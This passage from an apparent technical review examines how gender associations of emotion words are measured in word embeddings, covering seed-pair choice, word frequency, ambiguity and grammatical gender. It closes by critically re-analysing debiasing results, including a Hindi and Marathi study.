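Pleasant words lean feminine, while activated and dominant words lean masculine. With almost 20,000 words, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so a significant correlation may still be tiny. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes with the other. The correlation for dominance in GloVe is −0.20, which gives a share of 4%. In fastText, the share for dominance is about half of one percent. Most of the correlations are stronger among strongly gendered words, but leaving out the words in the middle tends to strengthen a correlation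 anyway.

These figures give a rough prediction for each of the four emotions. The prediction is the sum of the emotion's valence, arousal and dominance ratings, with high counted as 1 and low as −1, each multiplied by its correlation for all words. Anger words usually have low valence and fairly high arousal and dominance, so in GloVe the sum for anger is −0.07 − 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.39, which is masculine.

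| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Total, GloVe | Total, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | low | high | high | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Fear | low | high | low | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| Joy | high | high | high | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Sadness | low | low | low | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Only the signs and order of the totals are meaningful, so they are not gender scores. They also double-count some information, because pleasant words tend to be dominant too (the two ratings correlate at 0.49). Still, the prediction for anger is masculine in both embeddings, even if anger is treated as neutral in dominance. The prediction for sadness is feminine in GloVe and barely feminine in fastText. For fear, it is neutral in one embedding and masculine in the other. The prediction for joy is masculine in GloVe because joyful words are activated and dominant as well as pleasant. This is the opposite of both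 the stereotype and the Chinese result.

Caliskan and colleagues connect the valence result to the "women are wonderful" effect, the finding in psychology that people tend to describe women more positively than they describe men. By this calculation, a link between women and pleasantness is not enough to make "joy" lean feminine.

The bigger problem is that emotion words are a small minority of the lexicon, which covers general vocabulary. The most frequent masculine words in GloVe include "army", "kill", "champion" and "victory", and the most frequent feminine ones include "cozy", "lovely", "soap" and "cinnamon". Words like these could produce all three correlations even if no emotion word leaned either way. Repeating the calculation with only the emotion words would test this. It would be a small job, since Caliskan and colleagues have published their code and the ratings already exist.

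### Is emotion itself feminine?

Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, examined whether emotion words in general are closer to words for women than to words for men. They compared 16,426 volumes of 19th-century fiction from the British Library with every article that *The Guardian* published online from 2009 to 2018. They trained word2vec on the texts, took emotion words from the General Inquirer, an older set of word lists for analysing text, and measured how similar the top 20 were to words for women and for men.

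In the fiction, the mean cosine similarity was 0.101 for women and 0.056 for men. In *The Guardian* it was 0.078 for women and 0.089 for men, which Leavy and colleagues describe as almost equal. This is weak evidence that the stereotype faded over a century, because the collections differ in genre as well as date. Victorian novels are full of courtship and family life, while a newspaper is full of politics and sport. Comparing old novels with new ones, or old newspapers with new ones, would give better evidence of change.

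An embedding can acquire an association that the writers reject. Leavy and colleagues collected the nouns that followed "male" and "female", and in *The Guardian* in 2018 they found "male rage", "male pride" and "male anxiety", but also "female anger" and "female hysteria". Many of these phrases probably come from articles that discuss or attack stereotypes. A program that learns from neighbouring words still moves both "hysteria" and "anger" toward "female", which may partly offset the masculine lean of "anger" in other texts.

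Goodhew, Reynolds and colleagues (2022), in *The content of gender stereotypes embedded in language use*, represented gender with names instead of words such as "women". They used latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives word vectors from counts of which words appear in the same documents. Female names were closer than male names to words for traits that people consider undesirable in men, such as "emotional". This agrees with the results from 19th-century fiction and with the appearance of "emotionally" on the feminine list for GloVe. It does not show which emotions the word refers to. In everyday use, "emotional" suggests tears much more readily than rage, so it could be feminine while "furious" is masculine.

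Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, tested whether words for physical and emotional strength are more masculine than words for weakness. They ran WEAT with 15 strength words, including "confident", "dominant", "bold" and "shout", and 15 weakness words, including "timid", "vulnerable", "fragile" and "afraid". A positive effect size means the strength words are closer to the masculine seeds.

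| Embedding | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| Gender-balanced Wikipedia passages | 0.77 | 0.002 |
| Biomedical papers, neighbours within 30 words | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| Biomedical papers, neighbours within 2 words | 0.48 | 0.097 |
| Twitter | 0.20 | 0.297 |

All five effect sizes are positive, and three are statistically significant. Of those three, the Wikipedia result is the least reliable. Chaloner and Maldonado trained that embedding on a small collection of text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Its 7,400-word vocabulary lacks seven of the strength words and nine of the weakness words, so the test compares only eight strength words with six weakness words. The Twitter result is surprising, since one might expect more stereotyping there than in professional journalism. Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that hashtags and unusual spellings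 dilute a word's associations by spreading its uses over many variants.

The test is weak evidence about fear because "afraid" is the only one of the 30 words that plainly names an emotion, and the test doesn't score it separately. The result fits better with the finding on dominance in GloVe, where words for being in control lean masculine. If fear leans feminine in English at all, its association with weakness is a plausible reason.

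### Happiness in stories and around names

Word vectors can also measure how happy the text around a character is. In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this for 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. To define a happiness direction, they averaged the Google News vectors for "happy", "glad", "joy", "smile", "success", "succeed", "luck" and "fortune", and subtracted the average for "unhappy", "sad", "sorrow", "tear", "failure", "fail" and "unfortunate". A word's happiness score is its cosine similarity to that direction. They then averaged the word scores in each sentence or paragraph and assigned the result to the characters named there.

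In all three collections, the text around female characters was happier overall than the text around male characters. It also changed more when a character of the other sex appeared. In the synopsis of *Cinderella*, Ella's curve rises when she meets the prince and drops when she has to leave the ball, while the prince's curve is much flatter. Across the collections, rises and falls were both larger for women. Li and colleagues cite this study to explain why happiness and sadness both lean feminine in Chinese: if stories give women stronger feelings of both kinds, words for both will appear near "she".

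The happiness score is imprecise, which weakens the case for that explanation. Across 10,000 words that people had rated for happiness, the score correlated with their ratings at 0.53, which accounts for about 28% of the variation. It also mixes joy with success and luck. Two characters who appear in the same sentence get the same raw score, even if only one of them is happy.

The subject matter of the stories may also explain some of the difference. When Xu and colleagues grouped the words around leading characters in film synopses, they found themes of action, family and career for both women and men, but the fourth theme was romance for women and crime for men. Scenes of romance contain more pleasant words than scenes of crime, regardless of what the characters feel.

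The finding that women are surrounded by happier words does not hold for names. As mentioned earlier, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* found no clear difference between male and female names in a large set from a baby-name website, though a later passage in the paper reports that the male names were slightly more positive even in that set. With the smaller set that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had used in 2017, the male names were also slightly more positive.

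This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that pleasant words lean feminine. A correlation of 0.07, as in GloVe, is compatible with almost no difference between names. The lists of positive and negative words also include many words that don't name emotions. Jonauskaite and colleagues point out that "nice", "kiss" and "sceptical", from the same lists, are pleasant or unpleasant words but don't name feelings the way "joy" and "anger" do.

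## How far can these measurements be trusted?

Most emotion words lean only slightly toward one gender, so an error too small to matter for "nurse" could create or reverse the result for "fear". Researchers have found several such errors, mostly while studying words for occupations. No one seems to have published a test of these errors on a full list of emotion words, but we can usually work out which way each one would shift the results for "anger", "fear", "joy" or "sadness".

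### The choice of seed pair

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much a word's gender score depends on the choice of seed-word pair. They scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding, using each of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used separately. They then counted how often switching pairs changed an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation (calculated from about 48,000 common words), and how often the score kept the same sign.

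| Formula | Switches of pair that changed the score by one standard deviation or more | Occupations with the same sign for all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cosines | 69% | about a quarter |
| Projection onto the gender direction | 66% | about a quarter |
| Count of masculine and feminine words among the 100 nearest neighbours | 71% | fewer than 15% |

By projection, "surgeon" was masculine with "she" and "he" but feminine with "woman" and "man".

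Zhang and her co-authors also scored 58 words for personality traits, which are closer to emotion words. The traits come from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire listing what Americans considered desirable in each sex. "Cheerful", "affectionate" and "tender" are on the feminine side, and "aggressive" and "forceful" are on the masculine side. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the sign of each word's cosine score matched its expected gender, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance. Agreement was highest with "mother" and "father", at 0.45, followed by "gal" and "guy" at 0.39, "her" and "his" at 0.37, and "she" and "he" at 0.35. It was 0.07 with "woman" and "man", 0.01 with "female" and "male", and −0.08, slightly below chance, with "girl" and "boy".

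The pairs give different results because their difference vectors point in different directions. The average cosine between two of these vectors was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If words with no special connection to gender are scattered evenly around the space, two directions 60 degrees apart will give such a word the same sign only two times in three. A strongly gendered word keeps its sign because it lies far out along both directions, but most emotion words lie near the middle, so their sign can depend on which pair is used.

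Averaging over many pairs solves much of this problem. If the scores from different pairs correlate at about 0.5, as those angles suggest, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 0.91, for ten pairs. This probably explains why *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) reached a less critical conclusion. It combined 23 pairs and found that scores were mostly consistent across them. The studies of Chinese and English emotion words also averaged over many seeds, so the 2020 findings cast less doubt on them than on a study that uses only "he" and "she".

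A word list's consistency also depended on the text used to train the embedding. A list of mathematical words had high consistency in an embedding trained on a science forum, but low consistency in one trained on a history forum. A list of anger words might likewise be consistent in an embedding trained on novels but not in one trained on newspapers.

### Common, rare and abstract words

A word's gender score also depends on how common the word is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained word2vec and GloVe on the English Wikipedia. In both embeddings the most common words leaned masculine on average, and in GloVe the rare words leaned feminine. To test whether the text caused this, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and retrained both models. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but makes its neighbours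 meaningless, so a sound measure should find no lean. Yet common words still leaned masculine, with large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times, and rare words in GloVe still leaned feminine.

The likely cause is that Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million times. Embeddings partly reflect word frequency as well as meaning, which may put common words closer to "he", the more common pronoun.

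Word frequency may distort the best English evidence on emotion words. In GloVe, frequency alone would tend to make "happy" more masculine than "sad", because "happy" is the more common word. Jonauskaite and colleagues found this order in a GloVe embedding, so part of the feminine lean of "sad" may be an artefact. "Fear" is also common, so the same effect could hide a feminine lean in that word.

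Valentini and colleagues recommend an alternative that needs no vectors. It divides the share of words near masculine seeds that are "angry" by the same share near feminine seeds, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose "angry" makes up 300 of a million words near masculine seeds and 60 of 300,000 words near feminine seeds. The raw counts are five to one, but the rates are 3 and 2 per 10,000, so the ratio is only 1.5. This score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly masculine throughout. It is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations through synonyms.

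The vectors of rare words are also unreliable. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that even words with 100 to 200 occurrences often have different nearest neighbours in different embeddings. Random variation in training contributes little to the unreliability of gender scores. Du, Fang and Nguyen trained word2vec on Wikipedia articles 32 times with different random starting points, and only about one word in 1,000 had a poorly repeatable score, or one in 10,000 among common words.

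The choice of training text is probably a larger source of error. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes instability that results from the particular texts used for training. In word2vec and GloVe, this instability is worst for rare words, but in fastText it is the same at all word frequencies, probably because fastText learns from sequences of letters that many words share. This is a reason to prefer fastText for studying rare words such as "vexing" or "displeasing".

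Abstractness and word class can also make a word lean masculine or feminine. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compared the gender scores of about 40,000 English words in 12 language models, four of them static embeddings, with people's ratings of how concrete the words are. Abstract words leaned masculine in 11 of the 12 models, but the average correlation was only −0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Word class made more difference, with verbs scoring 0.29 standard deviations more masculine than nouns for physical things, and adverbs 0.33.

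Adjectives and nouns for states, such as "angry" and "anger", did not share this masculine lean. Mixing word classes in an emotion list can therefore skew the results in English as well as in Chinese. Anger may score as more masculine than sadness only because its list has verbs such as "resent" where the sadness list has nouns such as "tears".

### One vector per spelling

"Mad" can mean angry or insane, and for years newspapers used it mostly in "mad cow disease". "Cross" is an adjective for mild anger, a verb for going over a road and a noun for a Christian symbol. The single vector for "cross" is roughly an average of these uses, weighted by how often each occurs.

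A static embedding gives each word a single vector for all its senses, which can hide a gender association in one of them. Suppose 5% of the uses of "cross" mean angry and would have a masculine score of 0.10 by themselves, while the other uses score 0. Averaged over all its uses, the word scores 0.005, so the angry sense's association with men almost disappears.

Combining a word's different meanings in one vector can also create a gender association. Suppose an embedding ignores capital letters, one in ten uses of "joy" is a woman's name with a feminine score of −0.30, and the emotion scores 0. The combined score is −0.03, nearly half as feminine as the score for "sad" in Jonauskaite and colleagues' study. "Hope" could lean feminine in the same way, and "fury" could lean masculine because of the boxer Tyson Fury.

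Adding an ambiguous word to a list can change the result for the whole emotion. For example, "blue" usually names a colour, but adding it to a sadness list that contains only "sad" would change the average from −0.065 to −0.019, using that study's scores.

Keeping capital letters gives "Joy" and "joy" separate vectors, but some of the difference between their gender scores could be ordinary measurement error. Zhang and colleagues compared occupation words with their capitalised and plural forms, which should have the same social associations, and found many pairs whose scores had opposite signs. For example, the cosine score based on "she" and "he" was masculine for "surgeon" and feminine for "surgeons".

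Du, Fang and Nguyen found that the number of senses a word has in a dictionary barely affected how repeatable its gender score was. But an ambiguous word can have the same misleading score every time. Researchers can address this by reading a sample of sentences for each word and dropping words that mostly appear in a non-emotional sense. The English lists by Kiritchenko and Mohammad already leave out "mad", "blue" and "cross", but they include "great" and "serious".

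### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, French and Hindi, every noun has a grammatical gender, and other words in the sentence agree with it. A Spanish writer puts *la* before both *mujer* (woman) and *mesa* (table), and *el* before both *hombre* (man) and *libro* (book). "Table" therefore appears near some of the same words as "woman", and its vector moves toward the feminine seeds because of grammar rather than beliefs about women.

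The same rule applies to emotion nouns. In Spanish, joy (*alegría*) and sadness (*tristeza*) are feminine, and fear (*miedo*) is masculine. Anger has both feminine synonyms (*ira*, *rabia*) and masculine ones (*enojo*, *enfado*), so a researcher could find that it leans feminine or masculine depending on which word they chose.

The problem is harder to notice in Hindi, because the grammar fits much of the stereotype. The common noun for anger, *gussā*, is masculine, while *khushī* (happiness) and *udāsī* (sadness) are feminine. Verbs agree with these nouns as they do with nouns for men and women, so an embedding could reproduce "angry men, happy and sad women" even if Hindi speakers held no such belief. The noun for fear, *ḍar*, is masculine, which doesn't fit the stereotype. In Marathi, the usual noun for fear, *bhītī*, is feminine, so if the two languages have different scores for fear,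 that difference might also be purely grammatical.

The dictionary form of a Spanish adjective is masculine, so a list of anger words is likely to contain *enojado* and *furioso*, the forms used for an angry man. *Triste* (sad) and *feliz* (happy) have one form for both sexes. Comparing the anger list with lists of sadness or happiness words like these would tend to make anger look masculine.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, tried to separate grammatical gender from social gender in fastText embeddings for five languages. For each language, they trained a classifier on 6,000 inanimate nouns to tell masculine from feminine, and it was right more than 96% of the time. They used the classifier's boundary to find a direction for grammatical gender, then subtracted each word's component along it. A new classifier was still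 right about 75% of the time after one round, so they repeated this until accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance.

The Spanish noun *fuerza* (strength), for example, is grammatically feminine, but strength is stereotypically masculine. Its effect size was 1.0 in the feminine direction before the procedure and −0.01 afterwards.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan measured how much grammatical gender remained by using pairs of nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as the Italian words for "molecule" and "atom". They ran WEAT, whose maximum effect size is 2, to test whether the feminine nouns were still closer to words such as "mother" and "daughter".

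| Language | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| German | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Polish | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| Spanish | 1.83 | 1.23 |

In French, German and Italian, the remaining effects were no longer statistically significant. In Spanish, two thirds of the original effect remained after this treatment, so *tristeza* might still look feminine because of its grammatical gender. The study did not include Hindi or Marathi.

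Grammatical and social gender may not be fully separable. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) point out that Spanish literature often gives the moon (*luna*, feminine) qualities such as emotionality and softness. If writers treat feminine nouns as womanly, subtracting grammatical gender may also remove some real social association. Xiao and Li found the cleanest grammatical gender direction by placing nouns in neutral template sentences. Their method needs a separate vector for each sentence, so it works for Transformers but not for static embeddings.

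English and Chinese don't assign genders to nouns for things, so the results for those languages avoid this problem.

### Do the scores match what people think?

A gender score could be free of all these errors and still not reflect what people believe. Researchers test whether it does by comparing embeddings with people's answers.

Du, Wu and Lan (2019), in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, used answers from almost 84,000 people who played a game in which a participant sees a word and writes down the first words that come to mind. The researchers joined 12,217 words into a network, with stronger links between words that participants associated more often. They simulated gender spreading through the network from ten pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", and scored each word by whether it received more from the masculine or the feminine side.

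For occupations, people's direct judgements of gender correlated at 0.57 with the embedding scores and at 0.66 with the network scores. Across 11,311 words of all kinds, however, the two sets of scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 to 0.38, so each accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

Flaws in the network cause some of this mismatch. "Building" scored as masculine because people link both buildings and men with "tall". Participants also sometimes link words that only sound alike, such as "son" and "some".

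Direct ratings are a better standard. In the Glasgow Norms, which Scott and colleagues published in 2019, people rated 5,500 English words on nine scales, including how masculine or feminine each word seems. The correlations between embeddings and ratings of this kind are encouraging. Across 4,671 English words, they are 0.63 for an embedding trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for one trained on Wikipedia.

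But embedding scores that match ratings well across the whole vocabulary may match them less well among emotion words. The whole vocabulary includes plainly gendered words such as "king" and "skirt", whose associations are easy to detect. If the ratings of emotion words vary only half as much as those of words in general, the usual correction for a narrower range reduces a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. Comparing ratings and embedding scores for the emotion words alone would show whether the match is weaker.

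The accuracy of these measurements also depends on the seed words used to define gender. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people what they believed about kinds of people, such as doctors, thugs and toddlers, on 17 dimensions including gender, age and strength. They then checked whether embeddings put these kinds of people in the same order. Gender was among the dimensions that embeddings captured well, given good seed words. Using the words from the ends of the survey's own gender scale gave a correlation about 0.5 lower than using a set built around "he" and "she".

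Across all dimensions, the best embedding measures got about 75% of comparisons right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs that people agreed on, but much more erratic for beliefs near the middle of a scale. Joseph and Morgan didn't test emotion words, but if the same pattern applies, embeddings will be least accurate for words like "happy" and "fear", whose gender associations are slight.

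### What a convincing study would check

A convincing study of emotion words would use at least ten seed pairs and publish every word's score under each pair, so that readers can see which results depend on a single pair. It would also report a margin of error for each emotion's score. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate this margin by drawing new lists at random from the original target words and gender words, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score many times. With only five anger words, the margin might be wide enough to include zero. Training embeddings on several samples of the text would show how much the result depends on particular documents.

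The study would also need control words. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026), which compares embeddings trained on tweets with statistics on gender inequality, includes four sets of random words to show how strong a relationship chance can produce. Emotion words would be better served by closer matches, so "furious" could be compared with a hundred adjectives that are about as common and as abstract but name no emotion. If sadness words are no more strongly associated with women than their controls are, the association has little to do with sadness. Repeating the measurement on shuffled text would show how much of each score comes from word frequency alone.

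A researcher would have to read sample sentences for every word, to remove uses as names and unrelated senses and to note whether women and men feel the emotion or provoke it. In Spanish or Hindi, the researcher would also compare synonyms of opposite grammatical gender, such as Spanish *ira* and *enojo*, and use both the masculine and the feminine form of each adjective. Native speakers would rate the gender associations of the same emotion words, and the study would report how well the embedding scores match those ratings among emotion words alone.

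## What does debiasing do to emotion words?

The standard way to debias an embedding is to remove one direction from a space of several hundred dimensions. This makes "anger" as similar to "she" as to "he", but it barely changes which other words lie near "anger" and probably removes little emotional meaning. Kirtane and Anand's study of Hindi and Marathi, apparently the only published attempt to debias emotion words, reports much larger improvements, but many of them come from a step unrelated to gender.

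### Neutralising and equalising

Bolukbasi and colleagues begin by finding the gender direction g from their ten pairs of seed words. They then neutralise every word that is not gendered by definition, which means subtracting its component along g and rescaling the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

In the invented example used earlier, anger is (0.3, 0.954) and g is (1, 0). Subtracting 0.3 × (1, 0) from anger leaves (0, 0.954), and rescaling gives (0, 1). The cosine of anger was 0.81 with "he" and 0.33 with "she", and it is now 0.6 with both. Joy, at (−0.2, 0.98), also becomes (0, 1). Anger and joy end up with the same vector only because the example has two dimensions. In an embedding with 300 dimensions, they would still differ in the other 299.

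The last step, equalising, changes the gendered pairs themselves. "Man" has uses that "woman" lacks, so a neutralised "anger" could still lie slightly closer to one than to the other. Equalising gives both members of a pair the same vector apart from gender, and places them at equal distances on either side of zero:

w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g,

where ν is the midpoint of the pair without its gender component. Every neutralised word is then exactly as close to "man" as to "woman". The drawback is that equalising erases real differences in use. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and after equalising, the vectors no longer reflect this. Bolukbasi and colleagues also designed a softer version that preserves more of the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

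To decide which words to neutralise, Bolukbasi et al. (2016) listed 218 words whose dictionary definitions mention a sex or a family relation, then trained a classifier to find similar words. It labelled 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the Google News embedding as gendered by definition. All the others count as neutral. These would include nearly all emotion words by default, without anyone deciding whether a link between women and sadness is a stereotype.

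Most of the online workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the top 150 analogies that the embedding produced for "she" and "he" before debiasing, and in 6% afterward. One of the stereotyped analogies before debiasing concerned the expression of emotion: "she" is to "giggle" as "he" is to "chuckle". Debiasing changed scores on two tests of word similarity and one of analogies by no more than 0.4 points out of 100.

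Dev and Phillips simplified the method by projecting every word, including "he" and "she", and skipping the equalising step. Their embedding completed the analogy "he is to strong as she is to ..." with "weak" before projection and "stronger" afterwards.

### The Hindi and Marathi experiment

Kirtane and Anand applied projection to fastText vectors for Hindi and Marathi and measured its effect on the anger, fear, joy and sadness words in their lists. Their seed words were pairs such as the Hindi for "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "queen" and "king".

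They calculated the gender direction in two ways. The midpoint direction, which they label PCA, is the first principal component of the seed words' offsets from the midpoints of their pairs. The difference direction, which they label RIPA after an earlier measure of gender association, is the first principal component of the differences found by subtracting the masculine word in each pair from the feminine one.

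They then tried two ways of removing gender. Projection subtracts each word's component along the gender direction v, without rescaling:

w′ = w − (w · v) v.

Kirtane and Anand worried that this would damage words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "queen". They therefore also tried partial projection, which comes from Dev and Phillips:

w′ = w − (w · v) v + μ,

where μ is the average of the midpoints of all the seed pairs.

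The results are scores on the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) and Relative Norm Distance (RND), both multiplied by 100. An ECT of 100 means the same ranking for both genders, and an RND of 0 means no net lean toward either gender.

| ECT | Original | Projection, midpoint direction | Projection, difference direction | Partial projection, midpoint direction | Partial projection, difference direction |
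|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi anger | 57.2 | 94.5 | 38.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Hindi fear | 86.8 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Hindi joy | 75.2 | 96.1 | 81.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Hindi sadness | 63.1 | 88.4 | 56.1 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Marathi anger | 37.9 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| Marathi fear | 72.6 | 74.0 | 71.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| Marathi joy | 57.3 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Marathi sadness | 69.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 99.1 | 96.9 |

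| RND | Original | Projection, midpoint direction | Projection, difference direction | Partial projection, midpoint direction | Partial projection, difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi anger | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hindi fear | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hindi joy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hindi sadness | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Marathi anger | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
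| Marathi fear | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Marathi joy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Marathi sadness | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Kirtane and Anand conclude that anger is the most biased emotion in both languages because it has the lowest ECT. By RND, anger is the least biased emotion in Hindi, and sadness is the most. The two results are compatible because some Hindi anger words may lean masculine and others feminine, which would disturb the ranking used by ECT but mostly cancel out in the RND sum.

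Every RND in the table is positive, which means a feminine lean by Kirtane and Anand's formula, so neither score shows that anger is masculine. In Hindi, anger leans feminine the least and sadness the most, as the stereotype would predict. In Marathi, the order is exactly reversed. Grammatical gender may explain some of this. The length of the word lists may too, because RND is a sum and Kirtane and Anand don't say how many words they used for each emotion.

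Their summary of the best method also contradicts their tables. They write that partial projection works best with the difference direction (RIPA) for ECT and with the midpoint direction (PCA) for RND. The tables show the opposite for all four emotions in both languages.

A more serious problem with the difference direction is that it gave different results from the midpoint direction, although the two should in principle be the same. Projection raised the ECT for Hindi anger to 94.5 with one direction and lowered it to 38.1 with the other. The directions should match because the two members of a pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their midpoint. Measured from the midpoint, the members are plus and minus half the difference vector, so these vectors extend furthest along the same line as the differences.

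The most likely explanation is that the software first subtracted the average difference, as standard programs do. This would remove most of the gender signal and leave a direction along which the pairs differ from each other. Removing that direction would have no consistent effect on ECT. In the table, ECT fell in five of the eight cases and rose in three.

But then why did RND fall so sharply? The answer may lie in the lengths of the masculine average m and the feminine average f. For an emotion word p,

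‖m − p‖² − ‖f − p‖² = ‖m‖² − ‖f‖² − 2p · (m − f).

The term ‖m‖² − ‖f‖² is the same for every emotion word and has no effect on ECT. If m and f differed in length mainly along the removed direction, projection would shrink RND for all the emotions without improving their ECT. This explanation fits the table, where RND fell by 78% to 88% in all eight cases. It would also mean that most of the original RND came from the difference in length between the two averages, m and f, and had little to do with emotion.

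### The effect of adding the same vector to every word

Partial projection raised ECT to between 92 and 100 for every emotion, whichever direction Kirtane and Anand used. They suggest that it works best because it keeps a gender component, but that component is the same for every word. Partial projection differs from ordinary projection only in adding μ to every word, so it separates "king" from "queen" no better.

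Adding the same vector to every word vector can raise ECT without removing any gender. Suppose "he" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), so μ is (0, 0.6, 0). The table shows the cosines of three invented anger words before and after adding μ to all five vectors.

| Word | Vector | With "he", before | With "she", before | With "he", after | With "she", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| furious | (0.20, 0.20, 0.96) | 0.280 | −0.040 | 0.614 | 0.439 |
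| angry | (0.10, 0.32, 0.94) | 0.272 | 0.112 | 0.622 | 0.538 |
| annoyed | (0, 0.44, 0.90) | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.630 | 0.630 |

Before the change, "furious" is the closest of the three words to "he" and the furthest from "she". The rankings by similarity to "he" and to "she" are exact opposites, so the ECT is −1. Afterwards, both rankings run from "annoyed" to "furious", and the ECT is 1, a perfect score. But "furious" has the same gender component as before and is still clearly closer to "he" than to "she". The ECT rises because the addition makes "he" and "she" more alike (their cosine goes from −0.28 to 0.38), so other words tend to rank in the same order by similarity to either.

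Because the two methods differ only by μ, subtracting one result from the other shows how much of the improvement came from adding it. These are the average changes in ECT over the four emotions:

| Language and direction | Change from projection | Further change from adding μ |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, midpoint | +23.6 | +5.2 |
| Hindi, difference | −7.4 | +35.7 |
| Marathi, midpoint | +12.8 | +24.1 |
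| Marathi, difference | +3.4 | +31.5 |

With the midpoint direction, projection accounted for most of the gain in Hindi, but adding μ accounted for about two thirds of the gain in Marathi. With the difference direction, adding μ accounted for 90% of the gain in Marathi and more than all of it in Hindi.

Partial projection should have exactly the same RND as ordinary projection, because moving every word by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. But in the table its RND is lower in all 16 comparisons. Kirtane and Anand must have done something that their formula doesn't include. They may have rescaled the vectors to length 1 after adding μ, which would shrink every distance, or they may have moved the emotion words but not the seed words.

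Dev and Phillips say partial projection is functionally equivalent to ordinary projection, because it adds the same constant to the dot product of any two words. That is true if μ contributes only its component along the gender direction. The large differences in ECT suggest that Kirtane and Anand added all of μ. Dev and Phillips also proposed versions that keep part of each word's own gender component, which would have protected "king" and "queen" better.

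The most credible result is therefore that ordinary projection with the midpoint direction raised the ECT for anger from 57.2 to 94.5 in Hindi and from 37.9 to 58.2 in Marathi. This test is still lenient, because Kirtane and Anand used the same seed pairs to find the direction and to measure the result. They didn't test whether debiasing changed the behaviour of any application, citing a shortage of suitable datasets in the two languages.

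### Gender that survives in a word's neighbours

After projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". This is an indirect association: information about gender that survives in which words lie near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described the problem and proposed a measure of it. For two words w and v, they calculate how much of the similarity disappears when they remove the gender direction and rescale:

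β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v),

where w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors without their gender components. For "receptionist" and "softball", β is 67%, so most of the similarity comes from the fact that both words lean feminine.

For emotion words, β would usually be much smaller. Suppose "sad" has a gender component of 0.1, "receptionist" has one of 0.3 on the same side, and their cosine is 0.30. After projection, the cosine is (0.30 − 0.03) / (√0.99 × √0.91), or about 0.284, which is only about 5% lower.

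In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information survives in this way. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the Google News embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested whether it could predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tests. They repeated the tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to concentrate gender in a single number that users can delete.

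| Embedding | Sorting into two groups | Predicting the original lean |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News, debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
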